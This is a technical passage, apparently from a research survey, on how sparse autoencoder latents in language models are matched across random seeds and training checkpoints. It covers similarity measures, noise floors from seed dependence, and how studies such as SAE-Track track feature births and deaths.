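The Containment Index and the Jaccard index both measure overlap between the sets of tokens on which two latents fire. Stecher and colleagues use the Containment Index to arrange latents in a hierarchy, not to match them. Suppose one latent fires on 100 tokens and another fires on the same 100 and 900 more. The Containment Index is 1 as a share of the first latent's tokens and 0.1 as a share of the second's, and the Jaccard index is 0.1. Containment alone would match a narrow latent to any broad one that covers it. Both measures count weak and strong activations equally, so they depend on the threshold for firing.

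Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, drop the requirement that latents fire on exactly the same tokens. They represent each latent by the contexts where it is most active, weighted by activation. Optimal transport, which Suvorikova and colleagues apply to whole dictionaries, then gives the distance between two latents:

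$$D_{ij}=\min_{\pi}\sum_{p,q}\pi_{pq}\,C_{pq}.$$

Here $C_{pq}$ is the distance between the model's activations in contexts $p$ and $q$, and $\pi_{pq}$ is the weight moved between them. Two latents that never fire on the same token can still be close if they fire in similar contexts. The activations must all come from a single space, such as the later model's when comparing checkpoints.

### Effects and explanations

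To measure what a latent does, researchers ablate it: they subtract its contribution $z_i d_i$ from the activation $x$ and run the remaining layers, $F$, on the result. The effect is $e_i = F(x - z_i d_i) - F(x)$, and the similarity of two latents is the cosine of their effects over a sample,

$$s_{ij}=\frac{\sum_t e_i(t)\cdot e_j(t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t\lVert e_i(t)\rVert^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t\lVert e_j(t)\rVert^2}} .$$

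Suvorikova and colleagues show how this relates to the other measures. If the remaining layers respond to small changes like a fixed matrix $J$, then

$$s_{ij}=\rho_{ij}\,\cos(Jd_i,\,Jd_j),$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation without subtraction of the means. Two latents therefore need both similar firing and similar directions, as seen by the later layers, to have similar effects.

Li uses a stricter test that also compares the sizes of the effects. A pair passes if the squared difference between the two effects is at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. Li matched latents by decoder direction across dictionaries trained with different random seeds, in three combinations of vision model, layer and dictionary size. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed.

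This test requires running the later layers for every latent. A cheaper version compares the two contributions, $z_i d_i$ and $z_j d_j$, before they enter the later layers. When the decoder directions have length 1, the relative squared error is

$$1+q^2-2q\,c_{ij}\,\rho_{ij},$$

where $q$ is the size of the second latent's activations relative to the first's. If $q=1$ and both similarities are 0.7, the error is 1.02. Removing nothing at all would give an error of 1, so two similarities of 0.7 don't make one latent a good substitute for the other. The cheap version gave the wrong answer for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. In one case that persisted on new images, the error grew from 0.18 at the edited layer to 0.45 at the output.

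Finally, a language model can describe each latent from the text on which it fires, then judge whether two descriptions mean the same thing. Balagansky and colleagues score each pair 1 for different, 2 for maybe and 3 for the same, and average the scores. This method misses anything the descriptions omit, so two latents that respond to different sums might both be described as "arithmetic". A convincing description isn't good evidence of a real feature, because *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that latents can get high description scores even when the underlying model has random weights.

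*TRAIL-UKB* (2026), a study of a model of disease histories, matches latents by a combination of decoder direction, activation and descriptive "feature cards". Of the latents with at least 100 activations, 37% recurred in all three of the study's dictionaries for the same layer.

### SAE Match

SAE Match, the method of Balagansky and colleagues, compares dictionaries from different layers without running any text. Their dictionaries use an activation function called JumpReLU, which sets latent $i$ to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold $\theta_i$. Activations tend to be larger in later layers, and so do the thresholds. SAE Match therefore folds each threshold into the weights:

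$$w'_i=\frac{w_i}{\theta_i},\qquad b'_i=\frac{b_i}{\theta_i},\qquad d'_i=\theta_i d_i,\qquad \theta'_i=1 .$$

The latent's activation is now smaller by a factor of $\theta_i$ and its decoder vector longer by the same factor, so the reconstruction doesn't change. If $d_i$ had length 1, the length of $d'_i$ is the smallest contribution the latent makes when it fires. The method then finds the one-to-one assignment with the smallest total squared error between folded weights. For the decoder part, each pair costs

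$$\lVert d'_i-d'_j\rVert^2=\theta_i^2+\theta_j^2-2\,\theta_i\theta_j\,c_{ij}.$$

The first two terms add up to the same total under every assignment, so this amounts to maximising the decoder cosines weighted by the thresholds.

In Gemma 2, folding improved the matches, and latents kept similar descriptions for about five layers. Before the tenth layer, almost no matched pairs had the same description. Balagansky and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in sparsity between the early dictionaries, where the number of active latents per token ranges from 59 to 141 in the first five layers. Paulo and Belrose learned from the team behind these dictionaries that all of them started from the same random seed. This probably made them easier to match, so the good results are open to doubt.

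Using SAE Match across checkpoints would require several changes:

- Checkpoint dictionaries often use ReLU or TopK and have no thresholds to fold in. A latent's typical activation could replace $\theta_i$, but measuring it requires text, so the method would no longer be data-free.
- SAE Match gives every latent a partner. To record births and deaths it would need a gate, probably a different one for each pair of checkpoints, because the squared errors depend on the scale of the weights.
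- The two checkpoints may represent the same features along different directions. A researcher could run the same tokens through both, find the rotation that best aligns their activations (the Procrustes problem), and apply it before matching.

How much the last step matters depends on how different the models are. *Features of SAEs are universal* compares transformers trained from different random initial weights and finds that their residual streams differ by what looks like a random rotation. Checkpoints from one run share the same initial weights, so neighbouring ones should differ much less.

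### When directions rotate

A rotation can leave a feature's behaviour unchanged while lowering its decoder cosine. Suppose every activation $x$ becomes $Rx$ between two checkpoints, where $R$ is a rotation. If the dictionary's encoder directions $w_i$ and decoder directions $d_i$ become $Rw_i$ and $Rd_i$, each latent fires as before, because $(Rw_i)\cdot(Rx)=w_i\cdot x$. If the later layers also change from $J$ to $JR^{\top}$, each latent has the same effect on the output, because $JR^{\top}Rd_i=Jd_i$. Yet the cosine between $d_i$ and $Rd_i$ could be zero.

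Real training is messier, but Stecher and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pythia, where the firing patterns of lasting features settled long before their decoder directions. The reverse can also happen. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that even with perfect reconstruction, two latents can have a decoder cosine of 1 and never fire together, or a cosine of 0 and identical firing. That leaves four cases:

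| Decoder direction | Firing pattern | Matching by decoder cosine | Matching by correlation | What may have happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Continuation | Continuation | The feature continued |
| Changed | Same | Death and birth | Continuation | The feature rotated, or another feature fires on the same tokens |
| Same | Changed | Continuation | Death and birth | The feature changed its meaning, or the new dictionary detects it differently |
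| Changed | Changed | Death and birth | Death and birth | One feature vanished and another formed, or one feature changed a great deal |

When only the direction has changed, the effect on the output is the best additional evidence. A language model's output is a list of scores for a fixed vocabulary, so we can compare effects across checkpoints even if the internal directions have rotated. In the linear approximation, with $J_1$ and $J_2$ for the two sets of later layers, the similarity of the effects is $\rho_{ij}\cos(J_1d_i, J_2d_j)$. A high value supports a rotation, but a low value is harder to interpret because the model may now use the same feature differently. Li's test needs less compute but doesn't help here because it includes the decoder cosine.

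When only the firing pattern has changed, a researcher can apply the old dictionary to the new checkpoint. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) does this and also trains a separate dictionary for each checkpoint. If the old latent still fires on the same tokens as before, the model still represents the feature in a form the old dictionary can read, and the change is probably in the new dictionary. The new dictionary may not have been trained enough. According to *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, with longer training, the decoder directions of different dictionaries come to agree before their activations do.

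When both the model and the dictionary have changed, the old dictionary is also worth trying on the new checkpoint, because the new dictionary may lack a latent for the feature. But if the old latent no longer activates, the feature may have vanished or may have rotated to a direction that latent doesn't detect.

### Where to set the gate

The usual threshold for cosine similarity is 0.7, which accepts directions up to 46 degrees apart. Paulo and Belrose require the encoder and decoder matchings to pick the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both. According to EleutherAI's post, the reason for choosing 0.7 is that it excludes over 99% of latents for which the two matchings disagree. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* took a threshold of 0.7 on the decoder cosine alone from earlier work by Leask and colleagues, and *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse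 Autoencoders* (2026) adopted it in turn as a labelling convention. All of these studies compare dictionaries for a single frozen model, so they give no reason to think that 0.7 is right for two checkpoints.

Stecher and colleagues' correlation gate of 0.5 is also a convention. At that value, one latent's activation accounts for only a quarter of the variance in the other's.

In Li's results, no pair passed the output test unless its decoder and encoder cosines both exceeded 0.7, but in one setting 208 of the 512 pairs above that level failed. The best cosine thresholds for predicting a pass were 0.96 for the decoder and 0.71 for the encoder. A decoder gate of 0.96 would be too strict for matching checkpoints because it would record a death whenever a feature's decoder direction rotated by more than 16 degrees between them.

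When *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* varied the gate, the share of latents with a counterpart changed but the ranking of dictionary types stayed the same. If this carries over to checkpoints, a different gate will change the number of births, but a finding that births are more frequent early in training may still hold. A random baseline also helps, and *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* recommends reporting every score next to the score for random dictionaries. In that paper, dictionaries with little training seemed to reconstruct activations well, but their decoder similarity was within 1.5% of the random baseline.

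### Benchmarks of matching methods

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* cites an anonymous 2026 submission, *Benchmarking cross-seed feature correspondence in sparse autoencoders*, which compares cosine and optimal-transport matching. The submission evaluates both methods by ablation effects and by substitution tests, which replace a latent with its match in the reconstruction.

Cao and colleagues also ran a substitution test and compared descriptions on 100 sampled pairs per setup. The table gives their results for neighbouring layers. The loss is the model's prediction error after substitution, so lower is better.

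| Method | GPT-2: judged similar | GPT-2: loss | Gemma-2-2B: judged similar | Gemma-2-2B: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal transport over contexts | 68% | 3.775 | 59% | 2.7478 |
| Decoder cosine | 66% | 3.774 | 20% | 2.7477 |
| SAE Match | 56% | 3.776 | 17% | 2.7478 |
| Attribution patching (estimated causal influence) | 9% | 3.785 | 27% | 2.7480 |

Optimal transport did best on descriptions, by a wide margin in Gemma. But the language model wrote those descriptions from the tokens on which each latent fires, which is close to the evidence optimal transport uses for matching. In Gemma, all four losses on the substitution test are within 0.0003 of each other, so the test hardly distinguishes the methods. The GPT-2 dictionaries were trained on the residual stream and the Gemma ones on the output of a single component, the MLP, which may be why decoder cosine did so much worse in Gemma.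 Comparing two checkpoints at the same point in the residual stream is probably more like the GPT-2 case.

Cao and colleagues' most convincing test uses latents with a known meaning. They gave Gemma all 100 sums of two single digits and recorded each latent's activation at the equals sign. On a ten-by-ten grid of the sums, a latent for "the first number is 5" is active in a single row. Volunteers compared the grids of matched latents without knowing which method had produced each match, and they ranked the transport method's matches well above the others. All the latents in this test came from the same layer of one finished model, so no directions had rotated.

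## How many mismatches come from the dictionary and not from the model?

When a researcher trains two dictionaries on the same checkpoint and matches their latents, an unmatched latent can't reflect a change in the model, because the weights are identical. The unmatched share is therefore a noise floor. A tracker comparing two checkpoints will record roughly that share of latents as deaths, and about as many births, even if training has changed nothing.

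### Two dictionaries for one model

Paulo and Belrose measured this floor on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, with dictionaries of 32,768 latents. They trained both dictionaries on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the random seed, which determines the starting weights. Only 42% of latents passed their test, which requires a latent to have the same partner in the encoder and decoder matchings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, the figure was 30%.

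A strict gate explains only part of this. In an earlier blog post, EleutherAI also ran the comparison without a gate, counting a latent as shared whenever the two matchings agreed on its partner. The matchings still disagreed on more than 30% of the latents in a Pythia dictionary of 131,000. The same post reports a shared fraction of 53% for what appears to be the same experiment that later yielded 42%, so the floor is uncertain by perhaps ten percentage points even for one model and one rule.

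Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss function's many local minima. The starting weights determine which one a dictionary ends up in. Overlap fell when they added latents or let more of them be active at once, and rose with longer training. ReLU dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty agreed with each other more than TopK dictionaries did, even at equal sparsity.

Their January 2025 preprint calls latents without a counterpart "orphans", and the version published at ICLR 2026 calls them "unpaired". Many of them look like good features. One orphan fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given only this description predicted with 86.5% accuracy which texts would activate it. The matching paired it with a latent in the other dictionary that fires on single characters inside longer words, at a similarity of 0.10. If these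 dictionaries had come from successive checkpoints, a tracker would have recorded the concept as lost even though the model still had it.

Filtering by firing rate wouldn't remove all the orphans. The rarest latents tend to be orphans, but Paulo and Belrose also found a significant number of orphans that fire more often than latents with a counterpart in every seed.

### Reappearance probability

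A comparison of two dictionaries doesn't show whether the same latents would fail to match again with a third. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2's residual stream, each with 16,384 latents and its own seed. They took one dictionary as the anchor and counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent close to each of its decoder directions:

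$$\hat p_i=\frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95}\mathbf 1\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(d_i^{(0)},d_j^{(k)}\big)\ge 0.7\Big\}.$$

This is the latent's reappearance probability, and its mean across latents was about 0.75. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the dictionaries ("stable" latents), and 10% reappeared in at most 5% ("unstable" latents). The remaining 38% fall in between, although the paper describes the middle of the distribution as thinly populated. These latents must reappear a little over 60% of the time on average for the overall mean to be 0.75.

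The type of dictionary matters much more than the matching algorithm, as Gerasimov and colleagues found when they varied it on the same GPT-2 layer:

| Dictionary | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
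| HierarchicalTopK (one dictionary for several sparsity levels) | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

ReLU dictionaries have almost no unstable latents but reconstruct the activations less well. In the main TopK setting, more training reduced the share of unstable latents at first, but the share levelled off at about 8% with 10 billion tokens.

The effect of width is less consistent than Paulo and Belrose's results suggest. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the unstable share rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M but fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2. A researcher therefore has to measure the noise floor for her own model, layer and type of dictionary instead of using a figure from another study. The models in these comparisons have at most 8 billion parameters, and the floor for a frontier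 model is unknown.

### Do unstable latents matter?

Individually, unstable latents seem to matter little. Gerasimov and colleagues removed randomly chosen stable latents from GPT-2's reconstructions and, separately, four times as many unstable ones, to compensate for their lower activity. Removing the unstable latents barely changed the reconstruction and only modestly worsened next-word prediction, while removing the stable ones did much more damage. Suvorikova and colleagues sorted latents by energy in three small language models and found that the weakest ones, which together held 10% of the total energy, accounted for 28 to 40% of the mismatch between seeds. Counting every latent equally therefore shows more mismatch than weighting each by its energy.

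Unstable latents also differ from stable ones in what they respond to. The automatic descriptions of unstable latents often mention the spelling of words, such as names starting with "Mc". The word "substring" appears in 39% of these descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents. "Phrase" appears in 4%, compared with 32% for stable latents.

It would be wrong to dismiss them as noise, though. Let $X_s$ be the matrix of unstable decoder directions in dictionary $s$, and let $P_a(r)$ project onto the $r$ leading directions of the corresponding matrix in dictionary $a$. The share

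$$\frac{\lVert P_a(r)\,X_s\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X_s\rVert_F^2}$$

measures how well one dictionary's unstable latents cover the region occupied by the other's. Gerasimov and colleagues found that a projection taken from another dictionary did almost as well as one taken from the same dictionary. The individual latents differ between seeds, but the subspace they span is largely the same.

This subspace is still large. Its effective rank, a count of dimensions that gives less weight to the little-used ones, is 59 to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable latents. Even a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture about 60% of the variance of arbitrary directions. We therefore learn little about what unstable latents represent from knowing that they share a subspace this large.

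Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data to show how stable subspaces and unstable latents can occur together. They created 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, 80 with generic directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. Each artificial activation was the sum of eight features. When they trained TopK dictionaries from several seeds, the 80 generic features reappeared almost every time, but latents for the other 20 had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25. A dictionary can reconstruct points in a plane from many sets of directions, so the true set has no advantage. The dictionaries recovered the plane better than chance, but not the individual features within it. They describe this as one sufficient mechanism, which may not explain every unstable latent in a real model.

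If two dictionaries merely divide the same region differently, a combination of latents from one should be able to replace an orphan from the other. Li tested this in vision models by fitting a weighted sum of all the latents in the second dictionary to the contribution of each sampled latent in the first. Of the 7,680 matched pairs in the three settings, 3,814 were poor matches, with an encoder or decoder cosine of 0.7 or less. In each setting, the weighted sum reproduced the effect of removing the original latent for at most 11 of these pairs. This doesn't contradict the subspace result, because the test also requires the sum to be active on the same parts of the same images. But it does mean that a shared subspace doesn't guarantee that the missing latent can be reconstructed from it.

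### How seed dependence distorts track lengths

Consider a tracker with seven checkpoints, and so six transitions, which trains a dictionary with a new seed at each. Suppose the model doesn't change at all, and that 75% of latents find a match at each transition. If every latent has the same 0.75 chance, the share of tracks that survive to the end is

$$0.75^6\approx 0.18 .$$

If instead 75% of latents always find a match and 25% never do, 75% of tracks survive. In general, if latents have different rematching probabilities $p$ and keep them from one transition to the next, the share surviving $n$ transitions is the average of $p^n$. A rough version of the GPT-2 distribution has 52% of latents at 1, 10% at 0 and 38% at 0.6, which also averages about 0.75. It gives

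$$0.52 + 0.38\times 0.6^6\approx 0.54 .$$

So an average match rate of 75% is compatible with anything from 18% to 75% of tracks surviving in a frozen model.

Data from multiple seeds clearly indicate that some latents are more likely than others to have a counterpart in a new dictionary. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment, about 35% of latents had no counterpart in any of the eight other dictionaries. If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of a counterpart in each dictionary, only about 1% would have had none. In Li's three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed the output test. With equal and independent chances, about 0%, 3% and 24% of latents would have passed in all four other dictionaries, but 8%, 33% and 57% did.

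Track length therefore depends partly on how repeatable a latent is. In the rough GPT-2 example, 97% of the tracks that survive six transitions belong to latents that always rematch, up from 52% at the start. The death rate also falls with age. About 25% of the original tracks end at the first transition, 12% of those remaining at the second, and 2% of those remaining at the sixth. The model does not change in this example, but a researcher who saw these numbers might conclude that features are unstable when they first appear and stabilize later.

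A similar error could affect claims about which kinds of features last. Stable latents in GPT-2 are more often about phrases and less often about spelling, so a tracker would tend to report longer lifetimes for phrase-level features, even in a frozen model.

### The same-checkpoint control

The remedy is to measure the turnover that occurs without any training and subtract it. For a pair of neighbouring checkpoints, the procedure is:

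1. Train two dictionaries on the earlier checkpoint with different seeds, match them, and record the matched share $r$.
2. Train a dictionary on the later checkpoint with a new seed, match it to one of the earlier ones by the same rule, and record the matched share $m$.
3. Take $r-m$ as the turnover that the dictionaries alone don't explain.

Suppose $r$ is 75% and $m$ is 60%. In the raw record, 40% of latents die, but 25 of those 40 points would be expected even if the model had not changed. The remaining 15 points are a fifth of the 75% that a second dictionary would be expected to find. The comparison gives no information about the other 25% of latents, whose features may or may not have survived. Because $r$ varies between pairs of seeds, it is better to estimate it from several pairs than from one.

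The control is needed at every checkpoint because the floor may change during training. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share collapsed, leaving mostly unstable latents. The first checkpoints of a training run are close to random, so their dictionaries probably disagree more than dictionaries for the finished model. If so, using a floor measured only on the final checkpoint would overstate how much the model's features changed early in training.

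The control should also copy the settings of the tracking experiment, including how it uses seeds. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) compares language models before and after pruning, which sets some of their weights to zero. When two dictionaries were trained on the same model with different seeds, only 1.1 to 3.9% of latents were each other's nearest neighbour with a cosine of at least 0.7, compared with 50 to 80% between the original and a lightly pruned model. The paper presents the second range as 18 to 29 times above the noise floor. But changing a model shouldn't make its dictionaries agree better than leaving it alone. The dictionaries probably agreed better after pruning because those comparisons used seed 0 on both sides, which gave them a common starting point that the control lacked.

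If a tracking study uses one seed for all its checkpoints, a control with different seeds will overestimate the noise. Repeating the training with the same seed and data doesn't help either, because it should reproduce the same dictionary and give a noise floor of zero. The control could instead keep the seed and change the sample of text. Alternatively, the study could use a new seed at every checkpoint, which would make the control fair but the tracking noisier.

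The share of latents that match also depends on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on small samples with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of dictionary on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that passed Paulo and Belrose's test was 2% with 5 million tokens, 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million, so low reconstruction error doesn't mean that the latents are repeatable.

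In the same experiment, matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of latents at 5 million tokens and 83% at 50 million. These partners can still be poor matches. In one matched pair from a ReLU dictionary, with a similarity below 0.2, the first latent responds to the word "average" and the second to mathematical formatting. Both are number 2,782 in their dictionaries, which would be unlikely unless the dictionaries started from the same weights. The two methods may therefore give the same partner more because the latents started from the same weights than because they represent the same feature.

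Checkpoint studies require many dictionaries, which is a reason to train each one briefly. Stecher and colleagues trained theirs for 4,000 steps with a batch size of 64, and ran a control with more samples and steps. They match features by firing pattern, so the figures for Gemma don't carry over directly, but short training is a reason to expect many mismatches to come from the dictionaries.

The researcher can use reappearance probabilities directly to test a claim about one feature. Suppose the authentication latent first appears at step 20,000, in a share $p$ of the dictionaries she trains on that checkpoint. If the feature was just as easy to find at the previous checkpoint, the chance that none of $n$ dictionaries trained there would contain it is $(1-p)^n$. With $p=0.6$ and three dictionaries, this chance is 6%, so its absence from all three is fairly good evidence of a birth. With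 $p=0.05$, the feature would be absent from all of ten dictionaries 60% of the time. A handful of seeds is therefore enough to date the birth of a repeatable latent, but dating an unstable one would take impractically many.

### Making dictionaries more repeatable

Pooling latents across seeds is the most direct remedy. Gerasimov and colleagues combined the latents of several dictionaries, dropped near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 latents with the highest reappearance probability. After brief further training on about 2 million tokens, the new dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. It scored slightly better on two standard benchmarks, including one that measures how well descriptions predict activations (0.850 against 0.818), and slightly worse on two others. Some latents became less repeatable during the extra training, perhaps because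 less stable directions help with reconstruction.

For tracking, pooling requires training several dictionaries at every checkpoint. It also leaves out latents that rarely reappear, which might well include features that have just begun to form.

Changing the training method takes less compute. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on large weights to TopK dictionaries for Pythia-70M. The share of live latents found across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also left about 90% of the latents dead, with only 1,699 of 16,384 still live in one dictionary. The number of shared latents therefore grew much less than the share did, from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary dictionary of about 1,500 latents would learn similar features, but they didn't test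 one.

*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the standard encoder, which computes all the latents' activations in one pass, with a separate search for the best sparse combination for each activation vector. In four vision and language settings, the method's decoder directions were 17.6% more consistent across seeds than the average of six types of sparse autoencoder, and its activations were 35.9% more consistent.

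A researcher could also track the subspace that the unstable latents span, instead of matching them one by one. She would first align the two checkpoints' activations, as any comparison of decoder directions requires. She would then compute the projection share from one checkpoint's dictionary to the next and compare it with the share for two seeds at the same checkpoint. A drop below that baseline would suggest that the subspace itself had moved. This method could detect a change that noise would hide when matching single latents, but it couldn't identify which feature had changed.

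## What do studies find that train one dictionary per checkpoint?

Two dictionaries trained on the same unchanged model can disagree on half of their latents, so the results of a checkpoint study depend on how its dictionaries are initialized and how the researchers link them. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (Inaba, Kamoda and colleagues, 2025) compares whole populations of latents without linking individual latents. Xu and colleagues start each dictionary from the weights of the previous one and treat latents with the same index as the same feature. Stecher and colleagues train every dictionary independently and match the latents afterwards.

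| | Inaba and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Stecher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | LLM-jp, 150M to 3.7B | Pythia, 160M to 1.4B; two sizes of GPT-2 | Pythia, 160M and 410M |
| Start of each dictionary | fresh | previous checkpoint's dictionary | fresh |
| Association | none | same number | correlation of activations |
| Births and deaths | not recorded | impossible | recorded |

All of these models are small, and none of the findings below has a counterpart for a frontier model.

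### Comparing populations

Inaba and colleagues wanted to know whether a model trained on English and Japanese learns the two languages separately before it connects them. For each checkpoint and layer of the open LLM-jp models, they trained a TopK dictionary with 32,768 latents on Wikipedia text, half of it in each language. They call a latent English or Japanese if more than 90% of its strong activations occur in that language, and mixed otherwise. A second score measures whether the tokens that activate latent $i$ are related in meaning:

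$$R_i = 1-\frac{H_{\text{semantic}}(i)}{H_{\text{token}}(i)} .$$

$H_{\text{token}}$ is the entropy of the latent's distribution over tokens, and $H_{\text{semantic}}$ is the entropy after tokens with similar embeddings are grouped together. In the paper's example, 50% of a latent's activations are on "dog", 40% on "cat" and 10% on "hat". Grouping "dog" with "cat" removes most of the entropy, which gives a score of 0.66.

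In the middle layer of the 3.7B model, most latents are mixed during the first 400 million tokens of training, and their scores are low because they fire on unrelated words. Over the next few billion tokens, the share of mixed latents falls and the scores rise. One latent fires on "give", "gave" and "given", and another fires on country names in Japanese. Later the share of mixed latents rises again while the scores stay high, and some latents fire on both "assign" and its Japanese equivalent.

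The paper's first version, *How LLMs Learn* (Inaba, Inui and colleagues, 2025), covers six checkpoints of a 1.8B model, from step 10 to step 988,240. It labels the first 100 latents at each checkpoint by hand. Latents for single words become more common up to the middle of training, and latents for broader concepts after that. The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so the first 100 are as good as a random sample, but a share estimated from them has a standard error of up to five percentage points.

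This design doesn't associate latents across checkpoints, so it can't associate them wrongly. Two dictionaries may share fewer than half of their latents and still contain the same proportion of mixed ones. But the proportions don't show how the bilingual latents arose. The latent for "assign" could be a merge of an English and a Japanese latent, an English latent that began to respond to Japanese too, or a new feature that replaced both. Any of these would raise the proportion of mixed latents.

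Inaba and colleagues also tested whether the bilingual latents affect the model's predictions. They ran the same text through the finished 3.7B model and a checkpoint from about 2% of the way through training. They encoded the finished model's activations with its dictionary, kept 5,000 latents of one type, and added a tenth of their decoded sum to the checkpoint's activations. The checkpoint's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 22.43 to 21.96 with bilingual latents, 22.17 with Japanese ones and 22.28 with English ones.

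The effect is small, and it disappears at twice the strength with only 1,000 latents. Still, directions from the finished model worked to some extent in the younger one, so the directions at this layer can't have rotated completely in between.

### Starting each dictionary from the last one

Xu and colleagues call their method SAE-Track. For Pythia-410M, they trained the first dictionary on the untrained model's activations over 300 million tokens. They started each later dictionary from the previous one's weights and trained it on its own checkpoint's activations over only 5 or 15 million tokens. They covered every checkpoint up to step 22,000 and roughly every fifth one after that.

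The justification is that if activations change little between checkpoints, further training should change the dictionary little, so latent 512 should end up close to where it was. Xu and colleagues bound how far one training step moves the activations, but their bound doesn't extend to latents, and the later checkpoints they use are 5,000 steps apart.

To see what each latent responds to, they read the 25 or so contexts that activate it most at successive checkpoints. They distinguish token-level latents, which fire on one word such as "century", from concept-level latents such as the one for user authentication. In a random sample of 256 latents they found three patterns:

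- maintaining, where a token-level latent keeps firing on the same word;
- shifting, where a latent moves from one word to another word or to a concept;
- grouping, where a latent that fired on unrelated text comes to fire on one word or one concept.

Token-level latents are present at step 0, when most other latents look like noise. Concept-level latents are forming by about steps 5,000 to 11,000.

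The list has no births or deaths, and the method couldn't record any, because the dictionary has the same number of latents throughout and every track runs from the first checkpoint to the last. A new feature has to take over an existing latent. The method records this as grouping if the latent was noise, or as shifting if it stood for another feature, in which case the shift may be an identity switch.

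Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't strictly follow the initial features through training, partly because features merge, some checkpoints are far apart, and training a dictionary means selecting from a large pool of possible features. They describe SAE-Track as a tool for studying feature dynamics that doesn't guarantee consistent tracking.

Their best evidence that concepts form gradually doesn't require any tracking. They take the contexts that most strongly activate a latent in the final dictionary and run them through every earlier checkpoint. If $\mathcal{A}_i^t$ is the resulting set of activations at checkpoint $t$, the progress measure is

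$$M_i(t)=\overline{\cos}\big(\mathcal{A}_i^t\big)-\overline{\cos}\big(\mathcal{A}_{\text{random}}\big),$$

where each term is the average cosine between pairs of activations in a set. For concept-level latents, the measure starts low, rises fairly smoothly and levels off. For token-level latents it is high from the start, presumably because even an untrained model gives two copies of the same word similar activations.

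This calculation uses only the final dictionary, so a mismatch between checkpoints can't distort the curve. But we can't tell from this measure whether the model has a separate feature for the concept, because contexts about logins might also move closer together if the model has learned to represent computer code in general.

### What a warm start builds in

A warm start biases the results towards continuity, because a latent that further training doesn't change keeps its old direction even if the model no longer has the feature. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about the Gemma 2 dictionaries with a shared seed, but it is stronger for SAE-Track, where each dictionary inherits fully trained weights.

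Xu and colleagues compared the last dictionary in the series with one trained from scratch on the final checkpoint, and found similar loss, explained variance and sparsity. Two dictionaries can match on all three measures and still have different latents.

The other check was to run the method backwards, starting from a dictionary for the finished model and fine-tuning it on earlier and earlier checkpoints. This was meant to rule out the possibility that early features had used up the dictionary's capacity, leaving little for later ones. The curves for feature formation and decoder direction looked much the same in both orders, so the convergence doesn't depend on the order of the checkpoints. But the backward run also uses warm starts, so it has the same bias toward continuity.

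A more direct test would be to train a few fresh dictionaries at a late checkpoint and count how many inherited latents reappear in them. If latents from one fresh dictionary reappear in the others much more often than the inherited latents do, some of the inherited latents are leftovers from earlier checkpoints.

### Matching independent dictionaries

Stecher and colleagues trained dictionaries at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000, for four layers of each model. Their main result is a small group of persistent latents, or "carriers". Pythia-160M has 51 carriers among the 2,408 latents active at the end of training, and Pythia-410M has 49 among 4,114.

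By step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, 37 of the 51 features (73%) and 29 of the 49 (59%) were already present. The smaller model still predicted text badly then, with a loss above 5 nats, compared with about 2.9 at the end. A nat is the unit of cross-entropy when logarithms are natural. Stecher and colleagues conclude that the first 1% of training largely determines this group of features.

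Part of this follows from the definition of a persistent track, which has to be stable at four of the six checkpoints after step 0 and so must start by step 40,000. When Stecher and colleagues required five checkpoints, the share present by step 1,000 rose to 86%, and when they required six, it rose to 100%. Any track that covers all six checkpoints is present at step 1,000 by definition, though they take the increase as a sign that the result is robust.

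Checkpoint spacing affects another main result, that features emerge, die and reorganise about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. Mismatched dictionaries produce false births at every transition between checkpoints, however long the gap. The first 1,000 steps contain one transition and the remaining 142,000 contain five, so a constant number of births per transition would make the early rate per step 28 times higher.

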